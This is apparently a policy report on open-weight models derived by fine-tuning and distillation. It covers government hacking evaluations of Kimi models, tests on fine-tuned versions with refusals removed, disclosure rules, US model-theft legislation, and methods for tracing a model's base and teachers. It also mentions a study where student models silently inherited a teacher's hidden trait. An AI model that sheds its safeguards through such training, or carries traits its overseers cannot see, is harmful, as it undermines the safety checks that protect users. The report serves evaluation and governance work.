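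The evidence on distillation is thinner, and some of it suggests that a teacher's safeguards can limit a student. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, few of them would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks those requests. This is plausible, but the accusation that Moonshot used Claude's answers is disputed. Even if the explanation is correct, the protection would be weak, since a developer can fill the gap with reinforcement learning or another teacher.

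### Testing what others could make of a model

The original developer can test for some of this before it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

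Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges and gave it a computer terminal.

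| Area | What the extra training did | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | One point above OpenAI's closed o3 on one internal test and below it on the rest; about level with o3 on outside tests |
| Hacking | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error | Below o3 on the challenges; every model failed all five simulated networks without hints |

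OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was too. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

The study also includes a small experiment in distilling hacking skill. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from an early version of o3 didn't improve it. This is some reassurance about cheap distillation, but the experiment used only a few hundred challenges, none involving previously unknown flaws in real software. A developer with millions of answers from a 2026 model might get a different result.

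Testing a model before release can't account for teacher models and training methods developed later. OpenAI could only test gpt-oss with those of August 2025, but anyone who downloads it today can train it on the answers of much stronger models. A worst-case test therefore needs repeating as teachers improve. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing open models, because many small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

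The developer of the example model couldn't afford a test like OpenAI's, because the computing budget that the test assumes for an attacker is alone several times what the whole model cost. When the developer of a derived model is small, it makes more sense to require such tests from whoever publishes the base model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model in October 2026. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

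The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But the released version kept 83% of the improvement over K3, probably because hacking depends heavily on general coding and tool-use skills. The removal also did little to limit what an attacker could download, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Removing material at that stage can't erase what K3 learned in pretraining, and another developer could put similar material back. Filtering the pretraining data may work better. In a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, models pretrained without material on biological threats resisted learning it through 300 million tokens of further training, though they could still use it when a tester supplied it in the prompt. But filtering has to be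 thorough. OpenAI halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect.

K3.1 Pro also shows the risk of reusing a parent model's results. It shares its base with K3, yet its hacking score is more than twice as high. The Code's benchmark comparison should detect a change that large, but a rule based only on architecture or pretraining would miss it.

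Some developers delay releasing the weights instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of how the model performed in the company's own hacking tests. A delay gives defenders time to fix software and governments time to run their own tests.

### Government tests of open-weight models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together and published the results four days before its weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests:

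- **ExploitBench** has 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
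- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes called their results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. The simulated network also had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

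K3.1 Pro was much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new and better-protected networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. So despite the removed material, more training on the same base had brought K3.1 Pro to the level the best closed models had reached about five months before its weights were released. AISI published this result on 8 December, about five weeks after Moonshot's planned release date for the weights, so it could help defenders prepare but couldn't affect the release.

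An earlier CAISI evaluation shows why a general test is not enough. It includes DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek made mainly through more post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, R1 scored 87.5% and the update scored 89.0%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, R1 scored 16.7% and the update scored 35.5%.

Governments don't have to do all the testing themselves. Anyone with enough chips can test a model whose weights are published, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a security company testing its own copy. But outside testers choose the models that interest them, and few will choose a little-known fine-tune.

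### Gains from tools and extra attempts

Even a thorough test of a model can miss capabilities it later gains from what people build around it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these "non-model gains". They come from letting a model compute for longer, connecting it to tools and other software, or giving it restricted material such as classified data. In one example, a method for combining many attempts brought a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

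These gains cost little, and instructions for the software spread freely, so they matter for small derived models. However, Wallace and colleagues got little from such methods. Asking gpt-oss the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help, and none of their additional methods raised its hacking score by more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Goemans and colleagues argue that complex systems gain more from stronger base models, so the 2025 result may not hold for a model like K3.1 Pro.

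Because no tester can try every tool, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. The Code similarly requires testers to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. A regulator could specify, for example, a competent programmer with $10,000 of computing and one month. It would have to repeat the tests when better tools appear, at least for the strongest models.

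### A test plan for the example model

If a rule covered the example model, its developer could start by running the same tests on it and its base model, with the same tools and number of attempts. The developer needs to test versions of both models with refusals removed, and should keep those versions private and delete them afterwards.

Testing the original and derived models on the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. If each model answers a separate set of 500 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 6.2 percentage points. If both answer the same 500 questions and get different results on only 10% of them, the margin falls to about 2.8 points.

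| Test | Which model | Who runs it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sets of 500 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking | Base and derived, without refusals | Developer | $100 |
| Ten attempts at a simulated network, with tools | Base and derived, without refusals | Developer | $1,800 |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | Derived, as released | Developer | Under $100 |
| Expert evaluation of one risk, only if needed | Derived, without refusals | Independent evaluator | $40,000 |

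The network estimate allows 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit in the K3 test, and assumes that chips generate text at a tenth of their training speed. Long attempts could cost several times more. The estimate for the expert evaluation assumes two specialists at $1,000 a day for 20 working days, the period the Code describes as adequate for most risks.

The developer could reuse the base model's expert evaluation results, if recent ones exist, for any risk where its own model scores no higher than the base. It should always retest the safeguards, because the new training may have weakened them, and hacking ability, because the teacher models' answers included coding. If a dangerous skill improves by more than the margin of error, the developer should repeat that test with new questions before paying for experts. With ten tests, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show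 a false improvement, but less than a 1% chance that the same test will do so twice.

A model that is no better than its base may still be dangerous, because the base may be dangerous already. If the regulator tests popular base models itself and publishes the scores, small developers won't each have to pay for the same tests. When the regulator repeats developers' own tests, it should concentrate on models that scored just below the level that requires an expert evaluation.

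The developer can reasonably pay for the first three tests, which cost about $2,000, or less than 1% of what it spent on the model. Expert evaluations of three risks would cost $120,000, about a third of the model's cost, and a small developer might publish anonymously to avoid paying for them. The Code already lets small companies ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. A regulator could go further by choosing the evaluator and paying most of the bill, capping the developer's share at a fixed percentage of its spending. A fee on the makers of base models would be hard to collect from a Chinese company that gives its weights away, though it might seem fairer.

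## Duties to disclose what a model was built from

A developer can reuse a base model's test results only if it can show which base model it started from. A lineage declaration would record the base model, the teacher models whose answers the developer used, and the developer's own training. Several laws and licences already require parts of this record. But the most detailed rules don't cover the developer of the example model, and naming a closed model as a teacher can amount to admitting a breach of contract.

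### A sample declaration

The table shows what the example's developer could file. The details about the teachers and the mix of subjects are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, post-trained version of April 2025, with a checksum of the files | Find this model if the base turns out to be dangerous |
| Teachers | Four closed models, with the version, dates of use and means of access for each | Find this model if a teacher turns out to have a hidden flaw |
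| Outputs used | 250,000 answers with reasoning from each teacher, 10 billion tokens in all: 45% mathematics, 45% coding, 10% science | Decide which dangerous skills to test first |
| Post-training | One pass of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check | Judge whether the base's test results still apply |
| Compute at each step | Base 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, answers about 2 × 10²¹, fine-tuning 1.9 × 10²¹, reinforcement learning 4.8 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²³ | Apply compute rules, and add up the work of successive modifiers |

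A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a regulator can use it to recognise an exact copy of the base model even if it has been renamed. The developer already has most of this information, but would have to estimate the compute used to produce the answers.

The base field is the most useful in an emergency. In December 2021 a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, a free component of much business software, and companies spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. Models present the same problem, since a company can download one once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. With a register of declarations, a regulator could look up every descendant of a dangerous model and warn the hosts and businesses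 that use them.

A single missing declaration can stop a regulator from tracing a model back to the original, though. If 80% of developers at each step declare their base model, the regulator can trace only about a third of fifth-generation models (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

Disclosing a model's teachers matters because a student model can pick up traits from a teacher as well as skills. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the preference, but generally only when teacher and student shared a base model. A regulator worried about hidden traits would therefore want to know both a model's base and its teachers.

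The compute field would let a regulator add up the work of a chain of modifiers who each stay below the EU's one-third threshold.

### Existing disclosure rules

The EU has the most complete rules. The Code of Practice includes a model documentation form, which has a field for any general-purpose model that the provider modified and another for the models it used to generate synthetic data. The provider keeps the form and gives it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data using a Commission template. The template's section on synthetic data mentions distillation and has a space for naming the general-purpose models that generated the data. Open-source providers are exempt from most of the documentation but must still publish the summary.

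Together these duties cover both weights and outputs, but they apply only to providers, and the developer in the example isn't a provider under the one-third rule. The synthetic-data section also covers only data that the provider created or had someone create for it. A developer that trains on a public collection of another model's answers would list the collection elsewhere in the summary, where readers might not learn which model produced the answers.

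California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is less detailed but covers more companies. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a summary of their training data. It has no minimum size, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning, as a developer. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the developer used synthetic data generation, but it doesn't have to name the base model. The law defines synthetic data generation as making artificial data that statistically resembles "seed data", and a developer could argue that a million answers from teacher models to its own questions don't fit. The stronger argument for requiring the developer to name the teacher models is that they are the source of the dataset. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

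In China, companies must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Since 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China has also required apps to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. Users can therefore find out which registered model an app uses, but not which base model or teacher models it was built from.

Licences differ in how much they require developers to disclose. Since version 3.1, Meta's Llama licence has required anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs, or built from its weights, to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Kimi K2.5's licence requires products to display the model's name prominently only if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to a clause that a customer quotes in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on a software company's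 forum. Qwen3's Apache licence only requires the developer to pass on the licence and existing notices with the weights.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, modelled on the lists that some software suppliers give their customers. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record models and datasets. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees' report recommends creating such a bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. The committees are mainly concerned about Chinese models in American products, so a standard written for that purpose might include the base model but omit the teacher models.

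| Rule | Base weights | Teachers' outputs | Does it bind the example's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU training-data summary | Yes | Yes, if generated by or for the provider | No |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Partly | Yes, if Californians can use the model |
| China's display rule | Registered model only | No | Only if it runs a public service in China |
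| Hugging Face's base-model field | Yes | No | No, it is voluntary |
| Llama licence | Yes | Yes | No, it used no Llama model |
| Kimi K2.5 licence | Yes, in very large products | No | No |
| AI bill of materials | Yes | Possible | No, it is voluntary |

### Undeclared bases

In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built from Kimi K2.5. Users soon found the name Kimi in the address the software used to reach the model. The company then confirmed that Kimi was the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so the omission may not have broken the licence.

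A regulator who knew only Composer 2's name couldn't have worked out which rules apply to it, because that depends on its base model, K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* takes this as a sign that the base matters less than people assume, but Robinson's figures also imply that Cursor used three times the base's compute, which is nine times the EU's threshold for becoming a provider. Cursor would fall below that threshold only if nearly nine-tenths of its compute went on work the test doesn't count, such as generating practice answers. If K2.5 took at least as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, the total is at least about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's line for systemic risk.

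South Korea had a more public dispute in January 2026. The government was paying five teams to develop national AI models, on condition that they trained the models themselves. The head of a rival company accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Upstage presented its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. Another team, Naver Cloud, admitted that the part of its model that processes images used weights from Qwen. The government dropped Naver from the programme two weeks later, citing the borrowed weights among its reasons.

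The Korean test was about weights. Motif joined the programme the following month, and its Motif 3 was trained partly on text that other models had written. A developer can comply with a ban on inherited weights and still learn a great deal from other companies' models.

Developers are more open about teacher models when they have permission to use them. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its Inkling model itself but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that the company had a legal way to learn from K2.5. It would have had no such right with most closed American models.

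### When an honest answer is an admission

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, but developers do it anyway. Sokhansanj recounts that in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk acknowledged under oath that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's models. Few developers would willingly report such distillation on a government form.

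Under present law, a developer that admits building its model from another company's model would usually risk a claim for breach of contract and the loss of its accounts. Sokhansanj, writing about American law, thinks other claims would mostly fail. Text written by a model generally has no human author, so it has no copyright. Ordinary answers are hard to call trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), using permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, though opening false accounts to get around a block might.

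A bill in Congress would raise the stakes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April as H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
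- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- violate terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

Any one of these is enough, so a customer who pays full price under its own name can still commit an attack by breaking the terms of service. Training that complies with the terms does not count as an attack.

The State Department would publish a list of foreign attackers. The President could freeze their American property, and officials would consider adding some of them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. The bill counts only foreign companies and people as attackers, whatever country they are from. If start-ups in Boston and Lyon built the example model in the same way and broke the same terms, the Lyon company could face sanctions, while the Boston company would face only claims for breach of contract.

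Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their concentration on particular capabilities and how closely their timing matched another model's development. A full lineage declaration would include all of this information, and the bill does not protect a developer who discloses it voluntarily.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The vote was 43 to 0, after amendments, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists passage by the full House as the next step. The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the federal government to pass it. The administration hadn't used its existing powers by mid-October either. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*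 (2026) found that it had put no company on the Entity List for distillation.

### The argument over penalties

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around American controls on AI chips. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) adds that copied capabilities could help foreign militaries and that copies may lack the original's safeguards. It also argues that existing law is too weak against large, state-backed campaigns. Hansen hopes penalties would give the United States time to develop its own models safely.

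These arguments are strongest against organised fraud, which the first two parts of the bill's definition already cover. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes sanctions on industrial-scale fraud but would leave distillation itself alone. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) also supports targeted rules on unlawful extraction over sweeping restrictions on distillation.

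The third part of the definition, on breaches of terms, is much harder to defend. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at will, so private contracts would determine who could face federal sanctions. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes proposals to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and to protect open-source and safety research. The fraud requirement would also help with disclosure, because a developer that used its own name and paid its bills could name the models it learned from without risking sanctions.

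Critics also doubt that penalties can stop distillation. Anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, as Fedasiuk points out. The problem gets worse once a distilled model is public, because others can distil it in turn. If Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is true of K2.5, some of what K2.5 learned from Claude may have passed to Inkling without Thinking Machines needing to query Claude. H.R. 8283 wouldn't apply to that second distillation even if Thinking Machines were foreign, because K2.5 isn't a closed American model.

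But penalties could slow the leading copiers. Skills that have already reached an open-weight model can't be recalled, but copiers still have to extract the abilities of a new closed model, and Moonshot reportedly lost time when companies improved their defences. A delay of some months would matter for a dangerous new hacking skill, because defenders could use the time to fix their software. It would do little about the example model, because its developer could get most of what it needs from open-weight teachers.

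### Making distillation legal

By contrast, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said "I would do nothing" when asked what regulators should do about distillation, and suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), which quotes CNBC and TechCrunch. He wants smaller American developers to be free to train open-weight models on the answers of closed ones, using ordinary accounts rather than stolen credentials. He argues that the leading companies trained on other people's work without asking, and shouldn't dictate what customers do with the answers they buy. He most fears that a single company will end up controlling the best AI.

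The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2026), has proposed that Congress declare the collection of training data fair use under copyright law and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. The leading companies would give up control over their outputs in return for protection from copyright suits.

Either plan would remove most of an American developer's reason to hide which teacher models it used. It would also increase the number of cheap derived models, many of which would lack their teachers' safeguards, strengthening the case for testing them. Closed companies might respond by hiding more of their models' reasoning or charging more for it. Tan accepts that these companies need to keep charging a premium, and calls the balance "a tightrope".

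The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests a trade that would not change the terms of service. To get an antitrust exemption that let them cooperate on security, companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Depending on the licences, small developers could then use those models as teachers and freely disclose that they had done so.

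### Confidential filing and safe harbours

If the terms stay as they are, a regulator could keep declarations confidential and still use them to trace descendants and choose tests. It could publish the base model's name while withholding the teacher models' names. But a teacher model's owner could ask a court to order disclosure in a lawsuit, and other agencies might ask for the declarations, so a developer's lawyer would want the law to prohibit disclosure in both cases.

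A safe harbour would go further and protect a developer who declares honestly from penalties. Under a long-standing American programme, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, and NASA removes the names from the reports. Distillation is deliberate, so a developer would need broader protection than a pilot gets. The government can waive its own penalties, but Congress would have to say whether a declaration could be used as evidence in a private suit. Congress could reasonably exclude fraud from the safe harbour and let the teacher model's owner sue on evidence it had gathered itself.

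Suppose an honest declaration would cost a developer $1 million in legal claims, and a regulator catches one false declaration in ten. A developer caught lying pays the same $1 million plus a fine, so lying is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $9 million. A company that spent $350,000 on its model probably couldn't pay that. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of an honest declaration to $20,000 but doesn't protect developers who lie, lying costs $100,000 on average even without a fine, so honesty is cheaper. If the regulator caught only one in a hundred, lying would again be cheaper, at $10,000 on average.

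## Testing a claim about lineage

To catch a false declaration, a regulator needs a way to check where a model came from. Researchers have published several tests that don't need the developer's cooperation. The tests can identify a base model fairly reliably, especially when the weights are public. Identifying teachers is much harder, and researchers have barely tried the tests on models with several teachers, like the one in the example.

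### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay close to those of its base. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses this to compare two models with a simple fingerprint, without running either one. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with seven large tables of weights. The method measures each table's overall size by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives seven sequences of numbers per model, each with one number per layer. The method then correlates each sequence with the matching one from the other model and averages the seven correlations.

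Pairs with the same base all scored at least 0.997, and no other pair scored above 0.930, so the test separated the two groups perfectly. It was worse at telling whether two models with different bases came from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5, and its AUC (area under the curve) there was 0.850. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

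The test set was small, with about 110 pairs made up of 57 real pairs and a copy of each with a little random noise added to the weights. The noise barely changed the scores of models with a shared base, but it cut the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.617 to 0.029. The result for models with a shared base therefore looks much more robust than the result for models in the same series.

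A second measure compares the main directions in each table of weights, which turn as training continues. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the similarity to the original was 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a small dataset and 0.889 after fine-tuning on all of it. Meta's post-trained version scored 0.814. A regulator could use this measure to spot a developer who reports only light fine-tuning but did far more, though the score also depends on the training method and the kind of data.

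Neither measure shows which of two models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, work this out with a third model from the same family. The changes that turn a parent into two separately trained children usually point in unrelated directions. The changes that would turn one child into the parent or into the other child partly overlap, because both involve undoing the first child's training. If both children changed by the same amount in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two changes (0 for perpendicular, 1 for the same direction) is 0 when measured from the parent and 0.71 when measured from a child.

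This rule picked out the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs among 176 language models from 16 families. The correct answers came from uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face, so a false declaration would have counted as true. Under the study's formula, the difference also shrinks when the child changed much less than the third model did, which could be a problem for a light fine-tune.

### Using probabilities

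Some services keep a model's weights private but report the probability it assigns to each token of a given text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to reconstruct a whole family tree of models. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes that task's examples more probable, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. The probabilities should therefore rise for only one task from parent to child, rise for two tasks from grandparent to grandchild, and fall from child back to parent.

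For each ordered pair of models, they calculate the change in average log-probability on every task and score the pair as

largest increase − max(second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease)

The score should be highest when the first model is the parent of the second. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

They tried this on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, and 56% with similar examples that the models hadn't trained on. Guessing that every model came directly from the original base would have been right 32% of the time. The method also needs a list of every fine-tuning task and assumes that no model in the tree is missing or merged from several parents. An auditor will rarely know all of this. When the researchers had the weights, a simple measure of the distance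 between models found every parent-child link in the same trees, but did not show which model was the parent.

### Comparing mistakes

An investigator who can only query a suspect model can still learn something about the model it was built from. Examiners who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because many candidates will get the same right answer independently. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies the same idea to language models.

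The test first gives the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with the options in four different orders. It keeps 40 questions on which the source confidently chooses the same wrong option in most orders and an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. This stage requires the source's probabilities. The test then gives the 40 questions to the suspect model in all four orders and counts how many of its 160 answers match the source's. Choosing the questions takes about four and a half minutes on one chip, and checking a suspect takes 38 seconds.

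In one illustration, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model matched the source model on 39 of the 40 questions. A small Qwen3 model with a different base matched the source on 10, as many as guessing would produce.

The main test used 56 public models in seven family groups, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Stemma's AUC was 0.967. To accuse anyone, an investigator also has to choose a cut-off score. With a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of unrelated pairs scored above the cut-off, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. It found 93.5% in a separate test with different system prompts and sampling settings.

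Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier answers-only test by Ivica Nikolic and colleagues found 146 of 160 related pairs among the models that Li and colleagues collected, with one false alarm among 2,400 controls (counts calculated from the reported percentages). When Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the same test, it found only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, mainly because some models received plain text and others received it in a chat format. When every model received plain text, it found 81.6%.

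Stemma also can't tell a descendant from a sibling or a parent, because all of them share mistakes. It isn't designed to find teachers either. One model in the test set is a Mistral model fine-tuned on a DeepSeek model's answers, and the study counts it as related to Mistral only.

### Identifying a teacher

Because a student inherits no weights from its teacher, an investigator has to look for similarities in what the two models produce. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (October 2025), Shi, Zheng and colleagues propose a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. For image classifiers, they use the student's weights to generate artificial pictures that the student classifies confidently. They then show these pictures to the student and to each candidate teacher, and choose the candidate whose outputs best match the student's. They report accuracy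 gains of 59.6% and 71.2% over the best alternatives on two sets of images, and 20.0% for models that generate pictures from text.

The study did not test language models. Its method of generating pictures also relies on running averages stored in many image classifiers, which language models generally lack.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a method for language models. It requires the student's probabilities and an earlier version of the student, called the reference. The investigator collects each candidate teacher's answers to some public questions. For a candidate's answer y to question x, the score is

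log p_student(y | x) − log p_reference(y | x)

averaged over the tokens. The candidate whose answers gained the most probability is the likeliest teacher. Subtracting the reference's figure matters because some models write more predictable text than others. Without it, the method never identified two of the three teachers in the main experiment.

That experiment used 19 students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on about 1,000 answers from a single teacher. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models that had learned from R1, including s1.1, a successor to s1. But when the researchers used R1's final answers without the reasoning, the method failed on all seven. Companies that hide their models' reasoning to prevent distillation therefore also make distillation harder to prove.

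In those tests, the true teacher was always on the list. An investigator usually has to decide first whether any candidate was a teacher, so Rawat and colleagues also tried accusing the top candidate only if it led the runner-up by a wide enough margin. This rule caught 13 of the 19 students, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. The required margin also varies between teachers. When the researchers set the margin without using any of the true teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the list, the rule wrongly accused another candidate in 5 of 19 cases.

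Such results could easily mislead. In a trial on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the method ranked DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ as gpt-oss's most likely teachers. This is weak evidence that OpenAI copied a Chinese model, because the researchers had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss and used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead. R1 may also have learned from OpenAI's o1, in which case gpt-oss could resemble R1 because both resemble o1. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

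### Attribution from current answers

Developers often continue training a model after distillation, and outsiders may not have the version from before distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method that uses only the models' current answers. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the small model" becomes determiner, adjective, noun. It then counts sequences of three to five labels to build a profile of each candidate teacher, leaving out sequences that all the candidates use about equally.

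Some candidates' writing is similar to that of all the others, so for each candidate, SCOUT compares the student's distance from it with the other candidates' distances from it. The likely teacher is the candidate to which the student is most unusually close. If its lead over the next candidate is too small, SCOUT gives no verdict.

Jang and colleagues compared SCOUT with the reference-based method on 12 public models that other developers had built by further training R1's students, and on two sets of 19 small students similar to those in the earlier study.

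| Test | Rawat and colleagues' method | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 later models traced to R1, mathematics questions | 12 | 12 |
| The same models, conversation questions | 0 or 4, depending on the question set | 12 |
| 19 mathematics students, teacher found | 11 | 18 |
| The same students, false accusations with the teacher off the list | 3 | 0 |
| 19 conversation students, teacher found | 13 | 15 |
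| The same students, false accusations with the teacher off the list | 5 | 0 |

The researchers gave the reference-based method the correct earlier version in all of these tests. When they instead gave it a version that had already learned from R1, it traced only 3 of the 12 later models on mathematics questions. SCOUT's developers ran the comparison, so its advantage may be smaller in practice.

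SCOUT's results depend on the list of candidate teachers, and adding close relatives of the true teacher sharply reduced its accuracy. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tried, so a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used a given teacher.

### Several teachers at once

Rawat and colleagues tested students that each learned from one teacher's answers in the last stage of training. They leave mixtures of teachers and several stages of training to later work. The example model has four teachers, and its developer added reinforcement learning afterwards.

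The rules for reaching a verdict could make this worse, because both methods require the leading candidate to be well ahead of the runner-up. The case against any one teacher is likely to look weaker as a developer spreads its purchases more evenly. If four teachers contributed equally, the top two would probably have similar scores, and the investigator might get no verdict even with all four on the list.

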